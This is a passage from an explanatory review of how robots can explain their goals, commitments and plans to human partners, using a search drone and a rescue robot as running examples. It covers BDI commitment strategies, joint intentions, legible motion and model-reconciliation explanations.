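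Engineers can plan for this before training by using reward decomposition, one of the techniques Sado and colleagues list. The robot learns a separate estimate for each part of the reward, so when it turns back, the software can compare the expected gain from searching on with the expected loss from a flat battery. This gives the supervisor something like the trade-off in the table of drone plans, as long as the engineers divided the reward into parts that mean something to the supervisor.

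For a policy that already exists, Winikoff suggests policy graphs. A program observes the robot, builds a graph of which situations lead to which actions, and ascribes beliefs and intentions that fit the pattern. Other researchers have used such graphs to answer plain "why" questions, and Winikoff thinks they might support contrastive ones. However, several goals may fit the same behaviour. If every training flight was in mild weather, the battery may always have reached 20 units after about 40 minutes. A drone that turns back to protect its battery and one that turns back after 40 minutes would then produce the same graph. On a freezing day, the battery might reach 20 units after half an hour. The supervisor, told that the drone keeps a reserve, would expect it to turn back then, but it might keep flying.

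## How can a robot show what it is committed to doing and when it will change course?

The search drone's supervisor can know why it chose a goal without knowing how long it will pursue it. Suppose the drone sets off to search a gully on the far side of a ridge. The only way in is over a saddle, a low point in the ridge, and cloud, which the drone cannot fly in, settles there before it arrives. The drone might go home at once, wait for the cloud to lift, or fly up and down the ridge until its battery runs low. The supervisor has a team that could walk to the gully in an hour, so she needs to know which it will do.

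### Three rules for giving up

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies, which differ in what lets an agent drop an intention:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | The drone, when cloud closes the saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying to reach the gully |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Gives up once it believes there is no way in |
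| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Also gives up, because an agent may not hold a goal it believes it cannot achieve |

In their logic, the single-minded rule is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

Here φ is what the agent intends to bring about, such as having the gully searched. The diamond means "eventually" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means in every possible future, and "optional" means in at least one. The agent therefore keeps its intention until it believes φ is true, or until it no longer believes that any possible future leads to φ. The blind rule leaves out the second condition. The open-minded rule replaces it with ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ), which means the agent has stopped wanting φ.

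The single-minded and open-minded drones both give up because of the cloud, but they would act differently if the saddle were clear and the walker turned up safe at a road. The open-minded drone could drop the search because it no longer served a purpose, while the single-minded drone would carry on because it could still search the gully. The single-minded drone would also ignore a recall, unless its designer had made the supervisor's order a separate reason to stop. Rao and Georgeff describe a mixed strategy too, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A drone using it would stop searching the gully once told that the walker was safe, but during the search it would not switch to a route that looked slightly better.

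All these rules depend on what the agent believes, which may be wrong. A single-minded drone that mistakes thin mist for cloud will abandon a gully it could have searched. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention for ever, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. For a drone that cannot get into the gully, this would mean wrongly marking the gully as searched, and the supervisor would then send nobody there.

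Drones with different strategies for changing course fly exactly the same route while everything goes well. The supervisor cannot learn a drone's strategy by watching these flights, so somebody has to tell her.

### Why telling the partner is part of a joint commitment

Under any of these strategies, a drone could abandon its task without informing anyone. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows what goes wrong when partners have only individual commitments. In its example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing stops him from speeding away. If B recognises a street, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if both drivers are considerate, A may drive on when B's car breaks down, thinking that B stopped because he now knows the way.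 *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts such a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules without doing anything together.

Levesque and colleagues repair the convoy with a stronger definition. It relies on mutual belief, which means that both partners believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe three things:

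- They have not achieved the goal yet.
- They both want to achieve it.
- Each will hold it as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately found that the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to make that known. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* uses a version in which the agent must also make it known if it privately finds the goal irrelevant.

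Suppose the drone alone discovers that cloud has closed the saddle. It can immediately stop trying to reach the gully, but it is still committed to informing the supervisor, and this duty lasts until they both know that the search is off. A drone that flew home silently would break the commitment even if it had a good reason to turn back. The supervisor has the same duty. If she hears that the walker is safe, she has to tell the drone and anyone else still searching.

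Because of this duty, each partner can reasonably keep working when the other goes quiet. The supervisor can leave the gully to the drone because she expects to hear if the drone cannot search it. If both partners gave up at the first doubt, they would abandon many tasks that were going well.

Tambe gives examples of what happens when agents have no duty to inform their teammates. He built teams of simulated helicopter pilots and at first gave them hand-written coordination rules for each situation. In one run, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned a needless detour around it. Tambe replaced these rules with a general model of teamwork based on joint intentions, under which a pilot that ended a team activity would normally have to tell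 the rest. Because all the teammates were programs, the failures show why agents need to inform each other, but not how people would use the messages.

A third failure is harder to prevent. A scout crashed into a hillside, and its company waited indefinitely for a report it could not send. Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach mutual belief, but this may not hold over a radio link in the mountains. As a remedy, they suggest giving the commitment an expiry date, after which it lapses whatever has happened.

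### An announcement in four parts

A robot can turn this theory into a message that says what its current goal is, what it will do next, how long those steps are fixed and what would cancel them. The search drone might send this at 14:10:

| Part | The drone's announcement |
|---|---|
| Current goal | "I am going to search the gully for the walker." |
| Next steps | "I will cross the saddle at 14:15, search the gully from top to bottom and come back over the saddle at 14:40." |
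| How long they are fixed | "I will keep to this route until 14:40. If you have not heard from me by 14:45, assume that the gully still needs searching." |
| What would cancel them | "I will stop early if I find the walker, if cloud comes down on the saddle, if my battery falls below 40 units or if you recall me." |

The commitment expires at 14:45, so the supervisor knows what to conclude if the robot sends no message. Tambe's waiting helicopters lacked this information.

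At 14:13 the drone finds cloud on the saddle and sends a second message:

"I have called off the gully search. I cannot cross the saddle because cloud is on it. I have searched none of the gully. I will hover on this side of the ridge until 14:20, then fly home unless you give me another area. Please confirm."

As with a refused goal, the drone first reports that it is not doing the job. It then names a condition the supervisor has already heard, so she can recognise the change as part of the plan. She also needs to know how much of the gully is left to search. Tambe built in a similar step. When his scouts reported that they had finished, they added the enemy's position if the others needed it for their next task. The drone then makes a new commitment with its own time limit. It asks for confirmation because its message may not have arrived, and it should repeat the message if she doesn't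 answer.

Much of the first announcement could come straight from a BDI program. The plan has a context condition that the saddle is clear, and the battery limit belongs to a maintenance goal. The designer would still have to leave out remote possibilities, such as a bird strike, or the list would be too long to read. Leaving out a likely condition would be more misleading. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that when a robot explains what it is doing now, it also implicitly commits to what it will do next, unless it says otherwise. If the drone says only that it is searching the gully, the supervisor may take that as a promise to finish the search.

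People can also learn from a list of cancelling conditions what will not change the robot's course. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot near Los Angeles that patrolled a public boardwalk and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a distressed bystander tried to call the police by pressing the robot's buttons, but this did not reach them, and the robot continued its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest that such a robot could explain that only an authorised city official can redirect it. A bystander who knew this would have phoned the police instead.

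The four-part format is a proposal based on the theory, and the experiments below test only parts of it.

### Movements that reveal a goal

A teammate whose hands are full may be unable to read a message, but can often see how the robot moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of movement. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. Because the observer infers the path from the goal in the first case and the goal from the path in the second, the best path for one may be poor for the other.

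Suppose a robot is about to pick up the right-hand one of two bottles, which stand close together and equally far from its hand. The predictable path is a straight line, but early in the movement an observer can't tell which bottle the hand is going to. If the hand swings out to the right, the observer can tell sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model how the observer works this out. They assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, so that costlier paths are exponentially less likely. If the bottles are equally likely targets at the start, this gives:

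P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(cost from start to goal − cost from current position to goal)

In other words, a bottle becomes a more likely target as the hand makes progress towards it. If cost is simply distance, the two paths compare like this about halfway through:

| | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to right-hand bottle | 5.00 | 4.92 |
| Distance left to left-hand bottle | 5.74 | 6.65 |
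| Probability that the target is the right-hand bottle | 68% | 85% |
| Total length of the movement | 10.0 | 10.4 |

A small detour makes the robot's goal much clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa's software finds such paths automatically. It scores each path by the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal along the way, giving more weight to the early part, and then adjusts the path to raise its score.

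They tested the model with videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. They recruited 432 people online. Some watched a reach and stopped the video when they thought they knew the target. Correct answers scored higher the sooner they came. Legible reaches averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable reaches was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

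Other participants imagined the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. To be predictable, a robot therefore needs information about what its particular partner expects, and people may have no settled expectations of an unfamiliar machine.

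Exaggeration can also go too far. In some layouts, the software can keep raising the legibility score by making the path stranger, even though a real observer would start to think the robot was broken or had a different goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path may depart from the expected one. In the paper's studies, exaggeration up to that limit made the goal clearer, but going beyond it confused people and made them less confident. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) later tested legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and the results suggest that it improved performance, trust and comfort.

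A search drone could use the same idea by turning early and clearly towards the ridge. But legible motion works poorly when there are many possible goals. If the robot's target stands between two others, swinging to either side suggests the wrong one, so a straight path is its best option. Legible motion can also reduce safety margins. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the software moved the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that made the target clearer. Near a team on a rope, the drone should send a message instead of using its motion to signal its goal.

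### Lights, projected paths and augmented reality

Robots can also signal with lights and images. A flashing light on one side can show that a robot is about to turn, as a car's indicator does. A projector can draw the robot's path on the floor ahead of it. An augmented reality headset can add the path to the wearer's view of the scene, including parts behind a wall or in mid-air. These signals differ in how much of the plan they can show:

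| Signal | What it can show | How far ahead | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | Which goal the robot is moving towards | The current movement | Anyone watching |
| Light | A turn, a stop or a coded state | Usually the next movement | Anyone in view who knows the code |
| Projected path | Where the robot will go | The next few metres | Anyone near a suitable surface |
| Augmented reality | The route and later stops | The whole plan, if the designer includes it | People with the device |
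| Message | Goal, steps, time limit and cancelling conditions | As far as the robot has planned | People who can read or hear it |

A bystander often needs to know only the robot's next movement, but a supervisor planning the next hour needs more information than a light or a gesture can convey.

A route drawn on a map can mislead people about what a robot has committed to, because the line looks equally certain along its whole length. Chen and colleagues describe a control station that turns a vehicle's dashed route solid once the operator confirms it. The drone's display could similarly use a solid line for the fixed part of its route and a dashed line for the part it may still change. The line would still not show what could cancel the route, so the display would need a few words beside it, such as "if saddle clear".

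### Choosing when to speak and what to say

A robot that announced every action would soon become tiresome. Gong and Zhang, in *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed software that picks out the actions likely to puzzle a person and explains them beforehand. It works in four steps:

1. For each action in the plan, it predicts which task a person would think the action serves. If the answer is none, the person will probably find the action odd.
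2. It considers several moments to speak, no more than three actions before the odd one.
3. For each moment, it tries mentioning different tasks that the robot will do soon afterwards. It picks the combination that gives the person the best chance of making sense of every remaining action.
4. It puts the result into a template: "I will [action] in order to achieve [task]."

The predictions come from a statistical model that can link actions far apart in the plan. This matters because people reinterpret a robot's earlier actions after seeing later ones. For example, a person who wants coffee may be baffled when a robot heads for the living room, and understand only when it comes back with the coffee maker.

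Gong and Zhang tested the software with a simulated household robot that had to make coffee and clean a bathroom. Only the robot knew where everything was. Forty people recruited online stepped through its plans and flagged any action they found questionable. Half of them also saw the robot's sentences. The researchers had inserted an average of 1.75 random actions into each plan, so a perfect observer would have flagged only those. People flagged 3.03 actions per plan without the sentences and 2.48 with them.

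The sentences seem to have removed some needless criticism, but the averages do not show which actions people flagged. The sentences may have helped people understand sensible actions, or they may have made people more tolerant of every action, including the random ones. The second effect would be dangerous with a robot at work. The researchers also trained the model on labels generated from their own rules about what a person would think, so it has not yet learned from real people's confusion.

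The templates also leave out circumstances that explain the robot's actions. If the bathroom is locked and its key is in a bedroom, the robot might say, "I will go to the bedroom in order to clean the bathroom." This gives the goal but doesn't mention the key, which is the reason for going to the bedroom. People in Wang and colleagues' survey strongly preferred explanations that included such circumstances.

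### Explaining departures from a plan in a simulated rescue

Gong and Zhang's participants only watched, but Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, gave theirs a job to do while a robot departed from a route they already knew. Sixty people, mostly young adults, each worked with a robot that searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The robot was really a trained researcher who sent scripted messages. Participants watched a narrow view from its camera and exchanged text messages with it. They also had a paper floor plan showing its intended route, and marked on it victims, blocked passages and new openings in the walls.

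Each participant did two missions of 20 minutes. In each, four blockages and four openings gave the robot reasons to leave its route. The second mission added a wall that collapsed during the search and victims whom the team had to find within ten minutes. Chiou and colleagues assigned 15 people to each of four conditions:

- Always explain: the robot explained every departure unprompted and answered further questions.
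- Explain if asked: the robot gave reasons only when the participant asked for them.
- Explain if asked, after communication training: the robot behaved the same way, but in the practice session the participant had to start the exchange by asking it a question. In the other conditions, the robot started it.
- Never explain: the robot replied that it was unable to help.

In every condition, the robot also sent routine updates, such as which room it would enter next. The researchers added the training because most people in a pilot study never asked the robot for information.

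The four groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they recorded correctly (p = 0.73) or the share of blockages and openings they marked correctly (p = 0.14), which was the measure of shared situation awareness. Nor did they differ significantly in workload or trust. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs, people who always got explanations had more accurate maps than those who had the training (p = 0.02), but their maps were not significantly more accurate than those of people who never got explanations. This is weak evidence, because there were six possible pairs and no significant difference overall.

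The training made people ask more questions, but the extra questions were about things like the robot's location and progress. Trained people asked no more "why" questions than the untrained group that had to ask for explanations, and the extra conversation brought no measurable benefit.

Chiou and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of explanation worked best because, in a separate analysis across all the missions, performance and map accuracy both rose with the number of explanations and then fell. But they counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations, and grouped the unprompted explanations in the always-explain condition with routine updates. The fitted curves appear to peak at about one answered "why" question per mission. One explanation may be the right amount, but people who ask once may also be paying more attention than those who never ask, and be less confused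 than those who ask repeatedly.

The result may also reflect how easy the departures were to understand. Participants could often see the debris or the hole in the wall through the robot's camera, so the explanation added little. The robot also made no mistakes and had the same goal as its partner. When a drone turns back because of its battery, its supervisor has much less information about why. The pilot study may be more useful for that case, because if people rarely ask questions, a robot that waits for them will leave people uninformed.

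### When keeping to the plan is less safe

A commitment helps a partner by ruling out changes of plan, but some of those changes would make the robot safer. Suppose the wind rises while the drone is crossing the saddle, and the risk of losing it goes from 2 to 20 percent. A single-minded drone flies on because it still believes that it can reach the gully. Its rule depends only on whether success is possible, and an attempt can become reckless long before success becomes impossible. The designer therefore has to add a limit on risk to the cancelling conditions.

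A robot should not delay an urgent change of plan to tell its partner first. A drone that meets a climber in its path, for example, should stop and then send its message. Everyone else will act on the old plan until the message arrives.

Replanning can therefore be dangerous. Suppose the drone has announced that it will pass east of the team on the rope, and the team has moved west to make room. The drone then finds calmer air to the west. Flying there would save some battery, but it would send the drone straight towards people who moved because of its announcement. It should keep to the eastern route or ask first. If a gust makes the eastern route unsafe, it needs a third option that the team already knows about, such as climbing and hovering. Stopping is not always safe, since a car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash.

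How far ahead a robot should commit to a plan depends on how long its partner needs to act on it. If the rope team needs two minutes to move aside, the drone should fix its route past them at least two minutes ahead, and can leave the rest of the flight open. The scheduler on NASA's Perseverance rover has a comparable commit window. A longer window makes planning easier for the people around the robot, but leaves more time for the wind, the cloud or the walker to make the plan wrong.

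Adding more cancelling conditions reduces that risk but weakens the commitment. If the drone may change course whenever it finds a slightly better route, the rope team gains little from hearing the current one. The designer could let the drone change a fixed route only for danger, failure or a human order, and have it leave improvements for the next announcement.

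## What is the shortest explanation that is still complete?

To safely shorten an explanation of its plan, a robot has to work out which facts its supervisor can do without, and that depends on what she already believes. If it sent her everything it knows about its surroundings and itself, she would have to find the relevant facts on her own, perhaps while directing a rescue.

Suppose a robot is carrying a radio to a survivor in a damaged building. Its supervisor is outside with a floor plan from before the damage. The robot chooses route C, which takes 12 minutes. The supervisor knows how long C takes, but she believes that route A takes 8 minutes and that route B takes 15, because a locked door on B forces a detour, so she expects the robot to take A. She doesn't know that A is blocked, that someone has unlocked the door on B and cut that route to 10 minutes, or that smoke has since closed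 B.

### Correcting what the person believes

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a way to reconcile the robot's model with the person's. Each model consists of a goal, the starting facts, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs. The robot's plan has the lowest cost in its own model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that gives the plan the lowest cost there too. Every correction must agree with the robot's model; otherwise, the robot could justify its plan with a lie.

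In the formal sense, an explanation is complete if it meets this cost condition:

C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here π is the robot's plan and M̂ is the person's model after the corrections. The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and the right side is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. Before the supervisor hears anything, the two sides are 12 and 8. There are three differences between her model and the robot's, so she could learn any of eight combinations of facts:

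| What the supervisor has learned | A | B | C | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 15 | 12 | A |
| A is blocked | Closed | 15 | 12 | **C** |
| The door is unlocked | 8 | 10 | 12 | A |
| Smoke has closed B | 8 | Closed | 12 | A |
| A is blocked, the door is unlocked | Closed | 10 | 12 | B |
| A is blocked, smoke has closed B | Closed | Closed | 12 | **C** |
| The door is unlocked, smoke has closed B | 8 | Closed | 12 | A |
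| All three | Closed | Closed | 12 | **C** |

Chakraborti and colleagues define several kinds of explanation, three of which are complete:

- A full model patch gives the person every difference between the two models. For this robot, that means all three facts.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that meets the cost condition. Here it is "A is blocked".
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that meets the condition and will still meet it whichever of the remaining differences the person learns later. Here it is "A is blocked, and smoke has closed B".

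The shortest explanation works until a firefighter tells the supervisor about the door. The supervisor then believes that the robot could have taken B in 10 minutes, so its choice looks wrong again, even though everything she has heard is true. Mentioning the smoke fixes the explanation, because once she knows that both A and B are closed, hearing about the door makes no difference.

The supervisor is already right about route C, and her mistakes all concern the routes the robot did not take. A plan patch, Chakraborti and colleagues' term for an explanation that corrects only the person's beliefs about the actions in the plan, would therefore be empty and leave her mistakes uncorrected.

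An explanation that lasts can also differ entirely from the shortest one, instead of just adding to it. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. The shortest explanation is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be down, they will expect a separate crouching action and find the plan puzzling again. The paper's lasting explanation is that the torso must be down and that tucking the arm lowers it.

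The short form therefore suits a single question, while the monotonic form is better for a long mission, where explaining one plan might otherwise undermine the explanation of an earlier one. Even the monotonic form protects only against differences that exist when the robot gives it, so if a crew clears A ten minutes later, the robot has to explain again.

The definition also requires only that the explanation make the plan look best to the person. "A is blocked" meets that requirement without mentioning the smoke, which may be the greatest danger in the building. A supervisor about to send a medic along B needs to know about the smoke whatever route the robot takes. The robot should therefore report hazards separately from its explanations.

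The basic method gives every correction equal weight, but people may not weigh them equally. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that a plan can have several minimal explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Designers can weight the corrections differently without changing the search method, but they would need to find out from users what the weights should be.

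### Finding the corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software starts from the person's model and applies corrections, trying smaller sets before larger ones. After each change, it checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal. In the example, it succeeds with a single correction.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts at the other end, with the robot's model. The software looks for the largest set of facts the person can safely remain wrong about. If she doesn't know about the door, C is still the best route. If she doesn't know about the smoke, B looks better, so the software can rule out every larger set that includes the smoke. It rules out sets that include the blockage on A in the same way. Only the door can be left out, so the explanation consists of the smoke and the blockage.

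Three differences between the robot's model and the human's give eight models to check, but ten give 1,024, and each check may require solving a new planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues measured how long the search took on standard planning puzzles. They made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's, so no people took part. In one block-stacking problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Another problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds. The monotonic search skipped most of the 1,024 models, but it still took between 34 and 63 minutes on planetary rover problems.

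The explanations were often much shorter than the full patch. In the block-stacking problems, which had ten differences, a complete explanation needed two or three corrections and a monotonic one needed three to five. In a package-delivery puzzle with five differences, even the shortest complete explanation needed four or five. How much shorter an explanation can be depends on how many of the person's mistakes affect the choice of plan.

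A faster version replaces the full check with simpler ones, such as whether the plan works in the corrected model and whether each action in the plan contributes something. It can stop too soon and return an incomplete explanation. In two of the delivery problems, it returned three corrections when the shortest complete explanation had five.

Other robots have a more basic difficulty with the cost condition. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities, such as a drone that chooses between sectors while its battery drains. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, so no program can find the best plan in every case. The paper questions whether an explanation needs to show that a plan is optimal. Many supervisors may only need to know that the plan works and is better than the alternative they had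 in mind.

### Choosing a plan the person already expects

A robot can avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, which researchers call explicable planning. The robot chooses a plan that works in its own model of the task and is as close as possible to the best plan in the person's model, even if another plan would be more efficient.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their software considers pairs of a plan and an explanation, where the explanation makes that plan the cheapest in the person's model. Among these pairs it chooses the one with the lowest value of:

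|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ))

|E| is the number of corrections in the explanation. The part in brackets is how much more the plan costs than the best plan in the robot's own model, Mᴿ. The designer sets α, which determines how many corrections the robot will make to save one unit of cost.

Suppose the radio-carrying robot can squeeze past the blockage on A, but the route then takes 16 minutes. Route A needs no corrections but takes 4 minutes longer than C, so it scores 4α. Route C needs one correction and no extra time, so it scores 1. If α is 0.1, the robot takes A and explains nothing. If α is 0.5, it takes C and explains that A is blocked.

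In a demonstration set in a mock disaster, a Fetch robot with a low α cleared rubble from a passage and had to explain one change to the map. With a high α, it took its best route and had to explain three changes. The route the human commander expected was impossible, so even the plan closest to it needed some explanation.

A robot that conforms to mistaken expectations leaves them uncorrected. On route A, it would arrive 8 minutes later than its supervisor expected, and she would have to guess why. Worse, she would still believe that A was clear and might send people down it. The formula counts the corrections and how much less efficient the robot's plan is, but not what the person might do because of a false belief. Conforming makes more sense when the person's mistake affects only their opinion of the robot's plan, or when the radio link is too poor to send an explanation.

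### How people used the corrections

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments that tested these ideas on maps of a damaged building. In the first, which studied how people explain, each participant played the robot and justified 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve people had to show that each route worked and was the best available. Ten others had to do the same with as little information as possible.

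The first group mostly marked every difference between the maps, like a full model patch. The second mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People could therefore find the short form, but they did not prefer it when they had no reason to be brief, since the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry. The researchers had also told everyone to explain by marking changes, so the experiment cannot show that people would naturally explain plans this way. Some participants also compared the routes' costs in writing.

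In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander outside the building. Each saw 12 maps with a proposed route and had to say whether it was the best route or just one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation. Skipping a map did not affect their score. The researchers also warned that participants would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Participants earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

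On six maps, everyone saw the robot's best route. Those who asked for an explanation were randomly given a full patch, a minimally complete explanation or a version of the plan patch. On the other maps, some people saw either the route they would have expected or a compromise between that route and the robot's best.

Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. With the two complete kinds of explanation, the correct answer was always that the route was the best, so the plan patch gives better evidence. On some maps it could show only that the route worked, and people mostly recognised this. But the researchers analysed only people who had asked for an explanation, and did not compare them with people who had to judge the same routes without one.

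The theory was less accurate about when people would want explanations. Participants did not ask for one in about 40 percent of cases where the route was not the best on their own map, and they asked in about a third of cases where it was. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people are imperfect planners, whereas the method assumes they can find the best plan in their model as reliably as the robot can. The penalties may also have encouraged cautious people to ask. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, so a single setting of α is unlikely to suit everyone.

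*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* reports what the different kinds of route cost the robot in the same experiment:

| Kind of route | Average corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The one the person expected | None | 16 |

Avoiding explanations altogether nearly tripled the cost, although the averages come from different mixtures of maps. The rates at which people asked for explanations are also uncertain, because the paper reports 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have produced only 324.

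Some participants' own explanations suggested a way to shorten the corrections further. If the commander thought a corridor was blocked but has watched the robot drive through it, she can infer that it is clear. An explanation given afterwards can leave out whatever she has already learned from watching the robot succeed.

### When the robot does not know what the person believes

All of these methods assume that the robot has the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a real robot would have to learn it, and in the later study they defended the assumption for search and rescue, where teams start with a shared map. That is reasonable at the start of a mission, but half an hour later the supervisor has listened to the radio and talked to people coming out of the building, while the robot knows only what it has told her. It may not know whether she read its last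 message. The assumption is weaker still in a home, where *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic because people cannot be expected to tell a robot everything they believe.

Suppose the supervisor heard about the unlocked door before the robot explained anything. The robot still assumes she has the old floor plan and tells her only that A is blocked. She concludes that it should have taken B. The explanation was minimally complete for someone with the old floor plan, but not for her, because she knows about the door.

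*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people, describes how a robot can plan explanations that hold for several possible models at once. If the robot is unsure only about which of the three changes the supervisor knows, the monotonic explanation already holds for every possibility. After hearing that A is blocked and smoke has closed B, she will agree with the robot whether or not she knew about the door. The explanation would fail if she mistakenly believed something the robot had not considered, such as that a fourth route through the basement takes 6 minutes. A robot that tried to allow for every such belief would soon be sending everything it knows.

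The robot could ask the supervisor instead. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) notes that the robot may have to ask many questions to identify the right model, or give a lot of information to cover every possible model. A question can also change what the supervisor knows. If the robot asks whether she knows that the door on B is unlocked, the question itself tells her, and the robot will still have to mention the smoke. "Which route did you expect?" is a better question, because her answer shows which alternative the robot has to rule out. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) similarly relies on the person's contrastive questions.

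A learning program may not need a full copy of the person's model. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* instead trains a predictor of how an explanation will affect a person. The 2026 work on assistive robots uses a language model to infer the relevant difference between the person's model and the robot's from the person's question. For example, "Why aren't you using the main corridor?" suggests that the person thinks the corridor is open. But the person may know about the blockage and wonder why the robot cannot climb over it, so the robot should be ready for a second question.

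*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) works in the same model reconciliation setting but spreads the explanation over the course of the plan. The radio-carrying robot might mention the blockage as it passes the entrance to A and the smoke as it passes B. The supervisor has less to take in at once, and the robot can learn about her model from any objection she raises. But she learns about the smoke later, which could be too late for the medic.

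Sometimes the robot needs to remove one of the person's beliefs as well as add one. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) divides an explanation into facts for the person to add and beliefs for them to drop. For instance, if the supervisor had heard a false report of fire on C, facts about A and B alone would not make her accept the route, and the robot would have to tell her that the report was wrong. Here too, the robot works from an approximation of what she believes.

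### Settings for the length of a robot's account

Model reconciliation chooses which facts to give, but a robot also has to decide how to word them and how much of a journey to describe. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, gave a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University three settings for describing its routes through the buildings where it runs errands:

- Abstraction controls the vocabulary. The four levels run from map coordinates, through distances and turning angles, then simple left and right turns, to named places such as corridors and kitchens.
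- Locality controls which part of the route the robot describes: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark.
- Specificity controls the amount of detail. The robot can give an overall picture, a summary for each floor, or an account of every stretch of the route.

For a researcher who wanted the whole journey in detail, the robot listed seven steps from a third-floor office to one on the seventh floor, including the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. For someone who wanted only an overview of the last part, it produced "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

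The settings give 36 combinations, and Rosenthal and colleagues generated all of them for 24 routes. Detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the other settings, compared with 14 to 21 for summaries and 10 to 18 for overall pictures. Summaries and overall pictures were close in length partly because half the routes stayed on one floor, where a summary by floor is the same as an overall picture. The test shows that the settings change the length of the text, but nobody read the accounts to see whether they were useful.

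Even the longest account would not explain to the supervisor why the radio-carrying robot took C, because it would describe every corridor on C and leave out A. Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, distinguishes description from explanation using a robot that reports arriving by Fifth Avenue. The report is a description until the robot adds that this was the shortest path, which makes it an explanation. A robot could use model reconciliation to pick the reason and the verbalization settings to word it. The supervisor might then hear that rubble blocks the main corridor, while an engineer gets the coordinates.

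Later systems use language models for the wording. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a system with an alert mode for things that need the user's attention, an information mode without numerical values, and a debugging mode that includes everything. The system also records what it has told the user to avoid repeating itself. In *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024), Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues store a robot's history as a tree of summaries. When someone asks a question, a language model opens only the branches it needs, so it can search months of records without reading them all.

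### Trading understanding against workload

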